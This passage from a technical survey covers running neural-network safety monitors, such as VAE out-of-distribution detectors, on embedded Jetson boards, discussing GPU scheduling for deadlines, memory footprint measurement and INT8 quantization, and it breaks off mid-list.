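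Aromolo and colleagues generated sets of 4 to 12 tasks and checked which sets would meet all their deadlines. More sets would do so when networks were cut into pieces and scheduled using priorities than under AMD's scheduler, which runs whole networks in order of arrival. Two pieces per network usually worked best. With only four tasks, the extra time needed for three or four pieces sometimes made the results worse than under AMD's scheduler.

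This bound is proved, but it depends on measured times. If a piece is timed over 10,000 runs, the 3/N rule still allows up to 0.03% of later runs to take longer than the longest time observed, which is up to 11 runs an hour at ten inferences per second.

The same group had already developed a similar method for GPUs, using TensorRT. Nobody knows how long a piece will take until the compiler has optimised it, so their software times candidate pieces while it searches for cuts that meet all the deadlines with the least overhead. The vehicle then has to run the same builds that the software timed.

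*Pantheon* (Han, Zhou and Li, 2024) cuts networks into much smaller pieces on a Jetson Xavier NX and a Jetson Nano. Whenever a new job arrives, its scheduler sorts the queue by deadline and sends the next piece of the most urgent job to the GPU. Each scheduling decision takes 46 to 219 µs.

This method cuts a network only where all paths through it meet, because the GPU then has less intermediate data to save. For GoogLeNet, this reduced the time to save the data from 0.88 ms with evenly spaced cuts to 0.37 ms. The method also keeps layers that need little computation in the same piece as the compute-heavy layer before them, so that the software can still combine the two. This made several VGG networks 10% faster on average than cutting at every possible point.

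Sorting by deadline does not always put a monitor first. In the example, if the detector starts 20 ms before the monitor is ready, both have the same deadline. The detector may then keep the GPU, in which case the monitor finishes after 70 ms. This still meets the deadline, but the monitor would have finished within 30 ms under fixed priorities.

If the queue holds too much work, Pantheon shortens some of the jobs. Each network has early exits, extra output layers partway through that give a slightly less accurate answer. The scheduler picks the exits that reduce accuracy least, and it can do so after a network has started. The exits made the networks 14% to 21% larger. In a monitor, each exit would also need its own detector calibration because it produces different scores.

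In a test on a small autonomous car, Han and colleagues measured a deadline miss rate of 3.59%. At ten inferences per second, that would be about 1,290 late answers an hour. They give no proven bound. *RTInfer* argues that systems like theirs waste GPU capacity by running one urgent task at a time, and lose too much accuracy when many tasks arrive together. Its system instead runs several urgent networks at once.

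*DARIS* (Babaei and Chantem, 2025) also cuts each network into a few stages and runs several networks at once. It gives each stage a share of the deadline in proportion to the stage's longest recent execution time. If a stage is late, the next one moves up in priority. High-priority jobs always run, but low-priority jobs must first pass a capacity test.

In tests on a desktop RTX 2080 Ti with 50% more work than the GPU could handle, the system met every high-priority deadline. The low-priority miss rate was close to zero when the networks shared the GPU through streams alone, below 7% with MPS alone and as high as 25% with both.

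Those rates leave out the jobs that the capacity test rejected. In the ResNet-18 experiment, the tasks requested 1,530 inferences per second and the best set-up completed 1,158. All the rejected jobs were low-priority, so more than a third of the low-priority requests never ran. A safety monitor would have to be a high-priority task, and even then Babaei and Chantem do not guarantee that it will meet every deadline.

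### Stream priorities

A stream is a queue of GPU work inside a program. If the monitor's stream has high priority, its thread blocks (the groups of threads that make up a kernel) go to the SMs before any waiting blocks from the detector. Blocks that are already running finish first, but they are usually short. *Hummingbird* (2026) reports that 99.999% of blocks finished within 400 µs across a range of networks. At that rate, a detector that launches 1,000 blocks per image at ten images per second would have a block that runs longer than 400 µs about every ten seconds.

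Stream priorities are attractive because they need almost no extra software. But most frameworks offer only two levels, and a stream's level is fixed when the program creates it. Several urgent networks therefore end up at the same level, which is why Han and colleagues sort the pieces before they reach the GPU.

Priority does not stop networks from competing for caches and memory once they are running. *Strait* (2026) examines stream priorities in inference servers and reports that a network sharing a GPU could take more than 3.6 times as long as it did alone. Its kernels took over 3.4 times as long, and the gaps between them grew more than 6.6-fold.

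*Exploiting Dependency and Parallelism* treats stream priorities as too unreliable for timing analysis and does not use them. It schedules a single task whose kernels form a graph, such as a monitor with two encoders that can run in parallel. The method runs kernels in groups and gives each kernel SMs in proportion to its work, so that all kernels in a group finish together. For example, on a board with eight SMs, two kernels that would take 24 and 8 ms on one SM would get six and two SMs, and both would take 4 ms. Each group finishes before the next begins, which makes the total time easier to bound.

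The resulting worst-case bound was up to 32.8% lower than with earlier methods, and the measured time was up to 21.3% lower. This lowers C in the response-time formula. The analysis does not cover B or H because it considers only one task on the GPU.

Setting priorities between whole programs requires a different mechanism. *Enabling Transparent Priority Scheduling for NVIDIA GPUs* (Weaver and Bakita, 2025) presents a scheduler that keeps tasks in priority order and works with unmodified programs. While other work competed for the GPU, the maximum measured latency of a high-priority MobileNetV3 was 32% to 41% lower than with NVIDIA's scheduler. The work is early and does not establish an upper bound on latency.

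### Reserving time

A time budget limits how much GPU time less urgent work may use, for example 10 ms in every 100 ms. A deferrable server, one common form, lets a program save its budget until later in the period, so it can run for 10 ms at the end of one period and another 10 ms at the start of the next. If the budgeted program had the highest priority in the example, it could delay the detector's last piece from 80 to 100 ms. The monitor's next job arrives then and goes first, so the detector would miss its 100 ms deadline. A developer who reserves time for a program has to allow for this double delay when checking whether the others meet their deadlines.

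Zhang and Mueller use a deferrable server to let a car run object detection while it trains a network on the same GPU. Their software intercepts each kernel launch and uses earlier runs to predict how long the kernel will take. A training kernel can start only if its predicted run time fits within the time that object detection can spare. Neither the programs nor the GPU driver needs changes.

Object detection met 99.85% of its deadlines, compared with 98.4% for an earlier method that partitions the GPU. At ten frames per second, late results would fall from 576 to 54 an hour. The 99.85% is a measured success rate, although Zhang and Mueller call it a "guarantee rate". A training kernel that takes longer than predicted still blocks the detector until it finishes.

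A precomputed timetable can give a firmer guarantee. In *Hard and Soft Real-Time DNN Inference Scheduling on Heterogeneous Multi-Accelerator Systems*, Blanco, Russo and colleagues (2026) first build a timetable that meets every hard deadline under worst-case execution times. At run time, a learned scheduler proposes changes that make room for less urgent jobs. A separate check accepts a proposal only if the remaining jobs with hard deadlines can still finish on time. Otherwise the system returns to the timetable and drops the less urgent jobs in the proposal.

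Blanco and colleagues prove that hard deadlines are met however badly the learned scheduler performs. Their proof assumes that worst-case execution times are known and that a less urgent job can be cancelled partway through. A running kernel on an NVIDIA GPU is hard to cancel, so on a Jetson the developer would have to count the longest such kernel's running time as blocking time.

### Starting a fallback before the deadline

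*Deadline-Guarded Edge Inference with FPGA Preemption*, by Chen, Chen and colleagues, describes a system that keeps a smaller network ready in case the main network runs late. The main network runs on a Jetson AGX Orin, and the fallback runs on a separate FPGA board. At chosen layers, the software records how long the inference has taken so far. A small prediction model combines that time with the state of the GPU to estimate when the main network will finish. If the estimate is past the deadline, the FPGA starts the smaller network on the same image.

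An FPGA was chosen because its timing hardly varies, which makes it better than a GPU for a fallback that has to finish by a set time. Over 10,000 images, an 8-bit ResNet-50 averaged 10.36 ms on the FPGA, with a gap of 0.42 ms between the fastest and slowest runs. On the Orin GPU, the 8-bit version averaged 5.14 ms, but the gap was 12 ms.

The system reduced the deadline miss rate by up to a factor of 20. Chen and colleagues say that it guarantees every task's deadline, but their evidence is a lower measured miss rate. The prediction can be wrong, and when several networks are late together, their fallbacks must queue for the single FPGA.

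A timer could replace the prediction if the fallback is fast enough. Suppose the deadline is 80 ms and the fallback needs at most 10 ms on its own processor. The software can then wait until 70 ms and start the fallback only if the main monitor has not finished. If the fallback shares a GPU with the detector, the software would have to request it by 60 ms, because it might first have to wait 10 ms for a piece of the detector to finish. Prediction is more useful when the fallback takes up a large part of the deadline, since the software then has to decide long before it is clear whether the main monitor will be late.

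A fallback monitor also needs its own reference scores and alarm threshold. If it is worse at detecting rain than the main monitor, the car's rain detection will be weakest when the GPU is busiest.

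## What fills the memory and how to measure it

Every network that may have to run at short notice, such as a fallback network, has to stay in memory even while it is idle. On a board with 2 or 8 GB, a developer can run out of memory before running out of GPU time. A trained network's file size is a poor guide to the memory it will need, because the file holds little besides the weights.

| Part of the footprint | What it holds | When it appears |
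| --- | --- | --- |
| Weights | The trained numbers | When the network loads |
| Activations | Intermediate values between layers | During each inference, or reserved in advance |
| Scratch space | Temporary working data for particular kernels | During each inference, or reserved in advance |
| Inference engine | Software libraries, plus data kept for each network | At start-up |
| GPU context | The driver's own data for each process that uses the GPU | At the first GPU call |
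| Duplicate copies | Weights or images held once for the CPU and again for the GPU | Mostly during loading |
| Operating system | Linux, drivers and background programs | When the board boots |

A developer can calculate the weights and activations from the network's design, but has to measure most of the rest.

### The robot car's encoder, layer by layer

The robot car's VAE encoder is small enough to work through by hand. It takes a 224 × 224 colour image and applies four 3 × 3 convolutions, which produce 128, 64, 32 and 16 channels. A pooling step after each convolution halves the width and height. Three fully connected layers of 2,048, 1,000 and 250 values follow, and a final layer outputs 72 numbers, two for each of the 36 latent dimensions.

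A convolution has 3 × 3 × (input channels) × (output channels) weights, and a fully connected layer has (inputs) × (outputs). Each output channel or value also has one bias. The table assumes that every convolution pads its input so that the image keeps its size.

| Layer | Weights and biases | Output in FP32 | After halving |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Convolution, 128 channels | 3,584 | 25.69 MB | 6.42 MB |
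| Convolution, 64 channels | 73,792 | 3.21 MB | 0.80 MB |
| Convolution, 32 channels | 18,464 | 0.40 MB | 0.10 MB |
| Convolution, 16 channels | 4,624 | 0.05 MB | 0.01 MB |
| Fully connected, 2,048 | 6,424,576 | under 0.01 MB | – |
| Fully connected, 1,000 | 2,049,000 | under 0.01 MB | – |
| Fully connected, 250 | 250,250 | under 0.01 MB | – |
| Latent code, 72 | 18,072 | under 0.01 MB | – |

The encoder has 8.8 million weights, which take up 35.4 MB in FP32, 17.7 MB in FP16 and 8.8 MB in INT8. One fully connected layer holds 73% of them. This layer is smaller without padding, because the last feature map shrinks from 14 × 14 to 12 × 12, and the encoder then has 7.1 million weights.

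Activation memory is concentrated near the start of the network. The first convolution has 14 kB of weights, but its output takes up 25.7 MB. Removing a fully connected layer would therefore save a lot of weight memory but almost no activation memory.

Bansal, Yuhas and Easwaran (2024), in *Compressing VAE-Based Out-of-Distribution Detectors for Embedded Deployment*, report 67.42 MB for a similar VAE on a robot car with a Jetson Nano. That is close to twice the encoder's 35.4 MB because it includes the decoder, which they discard before deployment.

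Measurements by Bansal and colleagues show that a model's file size is a misleading guide to the memory it uses. They converted the VAE to 8 bits in several ways, each of which reduced the model file to about 18 MB. With dynamic quantization, which chooses the scale factors for activations during each inference, a forward pass took 90.56 MB. With static quantization, which fixes those factors in advance, it took 40.47 MB. They do not say whether the memory figures are peaks or sums over all layers.

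### Reusing buffers

Keeping the input and every layer's output until the end of an inference would take 37.3 MB in FP32. But a layer only needs its own input and output, so the software can reuse the memory that held older data. The first convolution then needs 26.3 MB, the first halving 32.1 MB and the second convolution 9.6 MB. The peak is 32.1 MB, only 14% less than keeping everything, because the first layer's output is much larger than the others.

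Reusing memory saves more when a layer has extra steps. The encoder that Bansal and colleagues describe normalises each convolution's output and applies an activation function before the halving. If both steps write their results to new arrays, the first layer alone produces three arrays of 25.7 MB each.

| How the software handles the activations | Peak in FP32 |
| --- | --- |
| Keeps every copy until the end | 96.0 MB |
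| Reuses buffers, but each step writes a new copy | 51.4 MB |
| Reuses buffers, and the extra steps overwrite their input | 32.1 MB |
| Combines each convolution with the steps after it, including the halving | 7.2 MB |

In the last row, the large array never reaches main memory. All four figures were calculated for the same network, and INT8 activations would need a quarter as much memory.

TensorRT reuses buffers automatically, according to NVIDIA. It also lets the application supply the memory for activations and scratch space, so networks that never run at the same time can share one buffer. If a detector needs 200 MB of this memory and the monitor needs 32 MB, a shared buffer takes 200 MB instead of the 232 MB that separate buffers would take.

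If the detector and the monitor share working memory, the software cannot safely split the detector into pieces and run the monitor between them, because the monitor would overwrite the detector's intermediate results.

### Scratch space, the engine and the GPU context

Some convolution kernels begin by copying every 3 × 3 patch of their input into a large matrix. Doing this for the encoder's whole second layer would take 58 MB, although the layer's weights, input and output add up to less than 10 MB. Many GPU kernels avoid the full copy, but the fastest kernel for a layer may still need a lot of scratch space.

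When building a network with TensorRT, developers can cap scratch space. TensorRT then skips kernels that need more and may choose a slower one, so developers must set the cap before measuring execution time. The default cap is the GPU's entire memory, and a build typically also keeps at least two copies of the weights in CPU memory, so developers should stop other programs before building on the target board.

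The inference engine also keeps some data for each network between inferences. In a sample log from NVIDIA's documentation, an unnamed network uses 29.8 MB of this persistent memory and up to 10 MB of scratch space. In another sample, initialising CUDA adds 535 MiB (561 MB) of CPU memory. That is eight times the encoder's FP32 weights and peak activations combined, though NVIDIA does not name the machine and the amount varies between platforms.

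*Managing Multi Instance GPUs for High Throughput and Energy Savings* (Saraha, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the context as relatively small and fixed. That is reasonable on a data-centre GPU with tens of gigabytes of memory, but a context of hundreds of megabytes would take up a large share of the memory on a 2 GB Nano.

The lazy loading option reduces this overhead by loading each kernel only when the program first uses it. NVIDIA puts the effect on performance below 1%. With lazy loading, a monitor's warm-up runs should cover every path through the program, because any kernels they miss will load when first needed, while the vehicle is driving.

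### What each tool counts

| Tool | What it counts | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sum of tensor sizes | Weights and activations | Everything else |
| PyTorch "allocated" | Tensors in use, and scratch space that libraries request through PyTorch | Cached blocks, GPU context, Python |
| PyTorch "reserved" | All GPU memory PyTorch holds, used or not | GPU context, Python |
| CUDA's free-memory query | Free memory as CUDA sees it | Memory that Linux could free by swapping |
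| Resident memory of the process | The process's pages in main memory, including libraries | Other processes and possibly some GPU memory |
| tegrastats | Memory in use on the whole board | Which program uses it, and peaks between samples |

PyTorch, a common framework for training and running neural networks, takes memory from the GPU driver in large blocks and keeps them for later use. Saraha and colleagues exclude unused blocks when they predict whether a job will run out of memory, because PyTorch can fill them with new tensors. This works if the job has its own partition. On a Jetson, no other program can use those blocks while PyTorch holds them, so "reserved" memory is the better measure of how much PyTorch makes unavailable to other programs.

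NVIDIA warns that the free-memory query can be inaccurate on boards with unified memory, where CUDA does not control the memory. *CUDA for Tegra* calls the result a fair estimate under QNX, a real-time operating system, because QNX has no swap space. Under Linux, the GPU may get more memory than the query reports if Linux moves other programs' data to storage. A developer with deadlines should not count on that extra memory.

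Yoo, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *When Spike Sparsity Does Not Translate to Deployed Cost*, show how much the readings can differ. They ran two PyTorch networks on an 8 GB Orin Nano, processing one image-like grid at a time. Although the networks predict fluid pressure in porous material, they are about as small as safety monitors.

| Network | PyTorch "reserved", peak | Whole board, peak |
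| --- | --- | --- |
| Spiking version | 108 MB | 3,061 MB |
| Ordinary version | 68 MB | 2,380 MB |

The whole board used 28 times as much memory as PyTorch had reserved for the spiking network. (Yoo and colleagues give the ratio as about 22, which is the result of dividing the other network's 2,380 MB of board memory by the spiking network's 108 MB of reserved memory.) Python, PyTorch's own code, the operating system and runtime buffers account for the gap. The two networks differ by 40 MB in reserved memory but by 681 MB in board memory, so reserved memory doesn't predict how much more of the board's memory one network will use than the other.

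Neither network would have run in this form on a 2 GB Nano. A compiled program without Python or PyTorch should need much less memory, but Yoo and colleagues did not test one.

### Why the readings must not be added

On a computer with a separate graphics card, adding process memory and GPU memory gives the right total. On a Jetson, the CPU and GPU share the same memory, so the sum may count some pages twice.

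In *Cache-Aware Conv3D Lowering Across Embedded World-Model Decoders*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran a video decoder on a 64 GB AGX Orin. With TensorRT, process memory peaked at 34.19 GiB and CUDA memory at 14.57 GiB. They do not add the two readings because they may overlap. The combined peak is between 34.19 GiB, if the readings overlap completely, and 48.76 GiB, if they do not overlap at all.

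In the same experiment, TensorRT reduced decoding time from 61.7 to 6.8 seconds but needed more memory. Ordinary PyTorch had used 8.23 GiB of process memory and 5.37 GiB of CUDA memory, while the working memory of TensorRT's 99 separately compiled pieces added up to 13.87 GB. Pieces that never run at the same time could share some of that memory, but Zhang and colleagues did not try this.

Memory readings for different processes also overlap. If the detector and the monitor use the same library, Linux can keep one copy in memory but count it in the readings for both processes.

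The safest way to find a monitor's footprint is to compare the whole board's peak memory use with and without it. The developer runs the board with all its other software, then repeats the session with the monitor added. Both sessions should include start-up, when duplicate copies exist. Linux also fills spare memory with recently read files, which it can drop when programs need the space, so the developer should record the kernel's estimate of available memory as well as the amount in use. Yoo and colleagues sampled the board every 100 ms, which could miss a short peak. Linux also records each process's highest resident memory, and that figure does not depend on sampling.

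### CPU and GPU on the same board

Abstreiter, Tarkoma and Morabito (2025), in *Sometimes Painful but Certainly Promising*, ran eleven language models on an Orin Nano, using either the CPU or the GPU. With weights in one 4-bit format, GPU inference used more memory than CPU inference, because the GPU alone used about as much as CPU inference did in total, and the CPU needed memory as well. The difference was greatest during loading, when the CPU and GPU allocations peaked together. The operating system and background programs occupied over 1 GB of the board's 8 GB, leaving less than 7 GB usable.

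A second 4-bit format partly reversed the result. Its files were smaller, but CPU inference used considerably more memory than with the first, and for the largest models it needed more than GPU inference did. Abstreiter and colleagues think the software rearranged the weights to suit the Arm processor and kept the extra memory throughout the run.

Language models have billions of weights, so the copies matter most. For a small monitor, the GPU context matters more. The encoder's weights and peak activations come to 67.5 MB in FP32 or 33.7 MB in FP16, and a temporary second copy of the weights adds at most 35 MB. On the CPU in INT8, they take 17 MB, and a process that never calls the GPU needs no GPU context. (INT8 can also change how well the monitor detects, which the next section covers.)

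If the detector already uses the GPU, running the monitor in the detector's process avoids a second GPU context but exposes the monitor to the detector's GPU errors. Running the monitor on the CPU in its own process avoids both problems, if the CPU is fast enough.

### Monitors that forecast

Some monitors process short lists of numbers instead of images. *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting* (Sharifi, Stocco and Briand, 2024) tests monitors that predict whether a vehicle is about to break a safety rule. In one case, an aircraft taxiing along a runway must stay within 5 m of the centre line. The monitor forecasts the aircraft's distance from the line over the next few seconds, using recent distances, the output of the aircraft's vision network and conditions such as cloud cover.

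Sharifi and colleagues compared four forecasting networks. The largest, a Temporal Fusion Transformer, took up about 175 MB once loaded. During inference, its memory use peaked at 700 MB when it forecast the next 12 seconds from the past 108. All four networks needed more memory for longer forecasts.

Sharifi and colleagues conclude that the forecasting monitor is practical because its 700 MB is 17.5% of the memory of a 4 GB Jetson Nano. But they measured the 700 MB on V100 data-centre GPUs and excluded the machine-learning libraries, which were already loaded. In the Orin Nano experiment, everything outside PyTorch's reserved memory took at least 2.3 GB. With a similar overhead, a 4 GB board running the forecasting monitor would use about 3 GB before the developer added the network it monitors.

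A shorter forecast would help. The same transformer was the most accurate of the four at three seconds, but not at twelve. Sharifi and colleagues treat three seconds as the minimum reaction time.

### How a memory shortage makes a monitor late

When main memory fills up, Linux can move pages (blocks of 4 KB) to swap space on a storage device. If a program then needs one of those pages, a page fault stops it until Linux has read the page back. The encoder's FP32 weights occupy about 8,600 pages. At 0.1 ms per page, reading them back one at a time would take 0.86 s, more than ten times an 80 ms deadline. Linux often reads several pages at once, which shortens the delay, but a memory card can take much longer than 0.1 ms per page. Swapping may have contributed to the Duckiebot's 800 ms response times.

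Linux tends to move pages out of RAM when no program has used them recently. A monitor reads its weights on every frame, so they are fairly likely to stay in RAM. The fallback network and the code that handles an alarm may go unused for hours, so a page fault is most likely when the car needs to brake.

Page faults can still occur with swap turned off, because Linux can discard program code and memory-mapped weight files and read them from storage again. Abstreiter and colleagues found that models too large for the board dropped out of memory between runs. Loading them took 17 to 53 times as long as loading the same models in the format that used less memory. When they gave the largest model a longer text, constant page faults slowed the CPU version sharply. The GPU version made the board crash and restart, which in a car would also stop the object detector.

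Fragmentation can cause a shortage even when enough memory is free in total. Two separate free blocks of 20 MB each in an allocator's pool cannot hold the encoder's 25.7 MB array. Either the allocator releases some blocks and requests new ones, which takes time during inference, or the allocation fails.

Partly filled blocks can also waste memory. Kang, Lee and colleagues point out in *RT-Swap* that CUDA's low-level memory functions allocate at least 2 MB at a time. They counted 1,321 memory objects in a ResNet, 1,009 of them smaller than 2 MB. Giving each object its own blocks raised the total from 1.4 to 3.5 GB, but packing the objects together added almost nothing. Giving each object its own blocks would likewise increase the memory used by the encoder's weights from 35.4 to 65 MB.

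If no memory is left, a request may fail with an error that the program can handle. NVIDIA warns of a worse outcome on some platforms, where the operating system grants the request and then kills a process because memory is low, possibly not the process that requested too much. A logging program that leaks memory for hours could cause Linux to kill the monitor, and a timing test of a few minutes would not reveal this.

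### Allocating everything at start-up

The simplest protection is for the monitor to request all its memory before the car moves and none afterwards, so that if memory is short, the program fails while the car is parked. The monitor loads its weights, reserves its largest activation and scratch buffers, and runs a few test images through every code path, including the alarm.

With TensorRT, the application can query how much working memory a network needs and supply a fixed buffer. It can also replace TensorRT's allocator with one that rejects requests above a budget. NVIDIA notes that plug-ins and CUDA itself can bypass this allocator, so the developer still has to measure memory use across the whole board.

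The drawback is idle memory, because each program always holds enough for its worst case, even if the worst cases never coincide. A detector that outputs a variable number of boxes also needs a firm limit on that number, because the limit determines how large its buffers must be.

DRIVE OS, NVIDIA's software for car computers, can reserve a pool of memory that all GPU programs share. NVIDIA's *GPU Memory Carveout Configuration and Tuning (CUDA and Graphics)* describes a pool of 2 MB pages, so 1,024 pages make 2,048 MB. Developers should size the pool for the peak memory use measured with all GPU programs running together. As with MIG on Thor, one program can still use up the shared pool.

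### Locking pages

A program can ask Linux to lock its pages in main memory so that they aren't swapped out. Locking the program's code as well keeps the alarm handler in memory. Locked pages leave less memory for other programs, which may then swap more, so the developer should lock only the monitor and whatever it depends on.

CUDA has its own kind of locked memory, called pinned memory, which the GPU can read or copy directly. Reserving it is slow, so the program should also do this at start-up. NVIDIA's 2026 release of *CUDA for Tegra* has separate guidelines for pinned memory on boards without I/O coherency, a hardware feature that keeps the CPU's cached data consistent with what other devices read and write. On those boards, which include the original Nano, the CPU accesses pinned memory without its cache, so a buffer that the CPU reads many times may be faster in ordinary locked memory.

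### Loading weights to a plan

If the networks do not all fit in memory, the software can move weights in and out on a schedule, so the delay is known in advance. RT-Swap does this on computers whose GPU has separate memory. Before the system starts, it sets the maximum amount of data each network may have to move and checks that every network can still meet its deadline. At run time, it copies one network's data to CPU memory to make room for another's.

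Kang and colleagues timed a move of 300 MB:

| Method | GPU to CPU | CPU to GPU |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary CPU memory | 192.6 ms | 93.9 ms |
| Pinned memory reserved in advance | 26.2 ms | 28.3 ms |

Block size also affects transfer time. Moving 300 MB of data out took 26.2 ms in 64 MB blocks. It took 35.3 ms in 2 MB blocks, because the software had to manage 150 of them, and 41.6 ms in 256 MB blocks, because it had to copy two full blocks, or 512 MB.

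RT-Swap's scheduler also treats loading and running as one step that nothing can interrupt, so each job loads its data at most once. Otherwise, an urgent network could push out data that another network had just loaded, and the second network would have to load it again.

This rule makes urgent networks wait longer. A detector that takes 28 ms to load and 70 ms to run could delay a monitor by 98 ms, even if the monitor's own weights stay on the GPU. A monitor with an 80 ms deadline would then miss its deadline before it started running. Splitting the detector into pieces would shorten the wait, but RT-Swap runs each network whole.

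In tests on an RTX 3090 with 24 GB of memory, at least 72% more task sets passed the deadline check than with earlier methods, and some sets needed nearly twice the GPU's memory. These results do not carry over to a Jetson, where the CPU and GPU share the same memory, so moving weights from one to the other frees nothing. In *Demand Layering for Real-Time DNN Inference with Minimized Memory Usage*, Ji, Yi and colleagues (2022) also object that using CPU memory as swap space does not work on every system.

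A Jetson has to load weights from storage instead. *SwapNet* (2024) divides a network into blocks and loads them in turn. It bypasses Linux's file cache, which would keep a second copy, and places the blocks in memory that both the CPU and GPU can use. *RTInfer* also loads weights on demand, and its scheduler accounts for memory layout to limit fragmentation.

Storage is too slow for most monitors to do this. Loading the encoder's 35.4 MB for every frame at 20 frames per second would require 708 MB/s, several times what a typical memory card can deliver.

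Experiments on phones support the same conclusion. *FlashMem* (Shu, Sanim and colleagues, 2026) loads weights while the network is running, which reduced average memory use by a factor of 2.0 to 8.4 compared with other frameworks. ResNet-50 needed 83 MB, against 140 MB with a framework that loads everything first. But every inference with FlashMem took 473 ms. The other framework took 1,470 ms to load and then only 33 ms per image, so its total time was lower from the fourth image onwards. A monitor running at 20 frames per second reaches its fourth image within 0.2 s.

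Planned loading makes more sense for a network that runs only occasionally, such as one for parking. If that network loads only when the driver selects parking mode, the monitor can use the memory it needs for the rest of the journey. The car has to wait for the network to load before it starts to park, but it can wait safely while standing still.

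## Cutting a network's cost: fewer bits, smaller inputs, distillation

Loading weights from storage for every frame is too slow for most monitors, so a monitor that does not fit in memory has to be made smaller. The usual first step is quantization, which stores the network's numbers in fewer bits.

### Turning real numbers into 8-bit integers

Quantization replaces a real number x with an integer q:

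q = round(x/s) + z.

The value recovered from a stored integer q is s(q − z), where the scale s is the gap between neighbouring values that the integers can represent and the offset z is the integer that stands for zero. The software clips anything outside INT8's range of −128 to 127.

Suppose a layer's outputs normally range from −1.0 to 4.1. INT8 has 255 steps, so the scale is s = 5.1/255 = 0.02, and a zero point of z = −78 maps −1.0 to −128.

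| Real value | Rounded x/s | With offset | Stored | Recovered | Error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −1.0 | −50 | −128 | −128 | −1.00 | 0 |
| 0.013 | 1 | −77 | −77 | 0.02 | 0.007 |
| 1.234 | 62 | −16 | −16 | 1.24 | 0.006 |
| 5.0 | 250 | 172 | 127 (clipped) | 4.10 | 0.90 |

Rounding changes a value by at most half a step, here 0.01. *Test-Time Model Adaptation for Quantized Neural Networks* (2025) models the error as equally likely to fall anywhere within that half step. Clipping error has no such limit; for example, outputs of 5 and 50 would both become 4.1. Clipping is a particular concern for a monitor because images unlike the training data are the most likely to push a layer's outputs outside their normal range.

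### Choosing the scales

Static quantization fixes the activation scales before deployment, although the activations, unlike the weights, depend on the image. *Unified Anomaly Detection methods on Edge Device using Knowledge Distillation and Quantization* (2024) describes the usual procedure, which is to run the network on sample inputs, build a histogram of each layer's values, and search for the range with the smallest error. Widening the range in the example to 9.2 would include the value 5.0, but it would also double the step to 0.04 and so double the largest rounding error for the other values.

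Dynamic quantization measures the range again for each image, so the value 5.0 stays within range. But the software must scan a layer's output before converting it, and one extreme value makes the steps coarser for the whole layer.

Sample inputs are hard to choose for a monitor because its most important inputs are the ones its developers did not collect. The 2024 paper uses random numbers from a normal distribution instead of images, but scales chosen this way may fit ordinary street images poorly. A developer who has some rainy images could include them when choosing the scales, as long as others are kept for testing.

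Weights often get a separate scale for each output channel. If one channel's weights reach 1.27 and another's reach only 0.0127, a shared scale of 0.01 rounds every weight in the second channel to −1, 0 or 1. With its own scale of 0.0001, that channel can use the full range from −127 to 127.

### Multiplying in 8 bits

A layer multiplies weights by inputs and adds up the products. The largest product of two INT8 values is 128 × 128 = 16,384, and adding two of those overflows a 16-bit integer. Hardware therefore adds the products in 32 bits, which has room for about 131,000 products of that size. The largest fully connected layer in the robot car's encoder adds only 3,136 products per output.

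With an offset of zero for the weights, the layer's real output is approximately

s_w s_x (Σ q_w q_x − z_x Σ q_w),

where w stands for weights and x for inputs. The second sum depends only on the weights, so the software can calculate it in advance. After adding the bias, the hardware rescales the 32-bit result to INT8 for the next layer.

### A reachability network on the AGX Orin

Dupoiron, Michaud and Roberge (October 2026) reported in *HERON* how precision and compilation affect a network on a Jetson AGX Orin. Like many monitors, the network outputs numbers instead of class labels, though it isn't a monitor itself. It takes a 3D map of obstacles around a robot arm and scores each 2 cm cube of space by the share of 50 hand orientations that the arm can reach there.

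| Version | Average time | Standard deviation | Mean error in score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FP32 | 872 ms | 160 ms | 0.0066 |
| FP16 | 575 ms | 83 ms | 0.0066 |
| FP16 with TensorRT | 146 ms | 21 ms | 0.0066 |
| INT8 with TensorRT | 115 ms | 34 ms | 0.0143 |

Most of the gain came from compilation. TensorRT merged layers into single kernels, and CUDA Graphs let the CPU launch the whole network at once. Together they made the FP16 version 3.9 times as fast with no measurable loss of accuracy. INT8 saved another 21% of the time but more than doubled the error. Covering 95% of the cubes then required a tolerance of three steps on the 51-step scale, up from one.

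INT8 also made execution times more variable than in the compiled FP16 version. If the times were normally distributed, P99 latency would be about 195 ms for both versions, and INT8 would be slower beyond the 99th percentile. Execution times rarely follow a normal distribution, and these figures come from only 100 samples, but they are reason enough to compare slow runs before choosing INT8 for its average latency. Dupoiron and colleagues chose INT8 to get as close as possible to ten maps per second, and the whole system reached 8.57.

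### Why fewer bits may save no time

In *Towards Practical Precision Agriculture*, Dimitrovski, Spasev and colleagues (2026) ran YOLO26s, a small object detector, on a Jetson Orin Nano Super to find fruit. The table shows their results for mangoes. The last column gives mean average precision, a score for how well the detected boxes match the real fruit, where 1 is perfect.

| Version | Network alone | With pre- and postprocessing | Power | Precision score |
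| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PyTorch FP32 | 29.2 ms | 36.7 ms | 13.1 W | 0.7228 |
| PyTorch FP16 | 29.5 ms | 36.8 ms | 10.7 W | 0.7233 |
| TensorRT FP32 | 12.2 ms | 19.5 ms | 14.7 W | 0.7205 |
| TensorRT FP16 | 6.2 ms | 13.4 ms | 12.3 W | 0.7208 |
| TensorRT INT8 | 6.1 ms | 13.4 ms | 10.6 W | 0.7015 |

Halving the bits didn't reduce the running time in PyTorch, probably because the GPU spent much of the time waiting for the CPU to launch kernels. Going from FP16 to INT8 in TensorRT also saved almost no time, and by then work outside the network took more than half of the total. The precision score dropped by 0.021 to 0.039 from the PyTorch FP32 baseline across the four kinds of fruit. The only clear benefit of INT8 was lower power use, which could still matter on a board close to its power limit, where two busy networks can force the GPU clock down.

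Converting between number formats can use up the time that quantization saves. If a layer has no INT8 version, the software has to convert its input to floating point and its output back to INT8. The first convolution in the robot car's encoder outputs 6.4 million values. Reading them in INT8 and writing them in FP16 moves 19 MB, which takes at least 0.19 ms on an Orin Nano, plus the time to launch the kernel.

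Some processors, including the original Jetson Nano's GPU, have no fast 8-bit units. Yuhas and Easwaran ran their 8-bit networks on that board's CPU.

### The optical-flow monitor of 2021

An early attempt to quantize monitors shows how much an unsupported layer can cost. Feng, Ng and Easwaran (2021), in *Improving Variational Autoencoder based Out-of-Distribution Detection for Embedded Real-time Applications*, built a monitor for unusual motion. It computes optical flow between camera frames and feeds the horizontal and vertical parts to two separate encoders. To run it on a Raspberry Pi 3B+ with a Google Edge TPU, an accelerator for 8-bit networks, they converted it in four steps:

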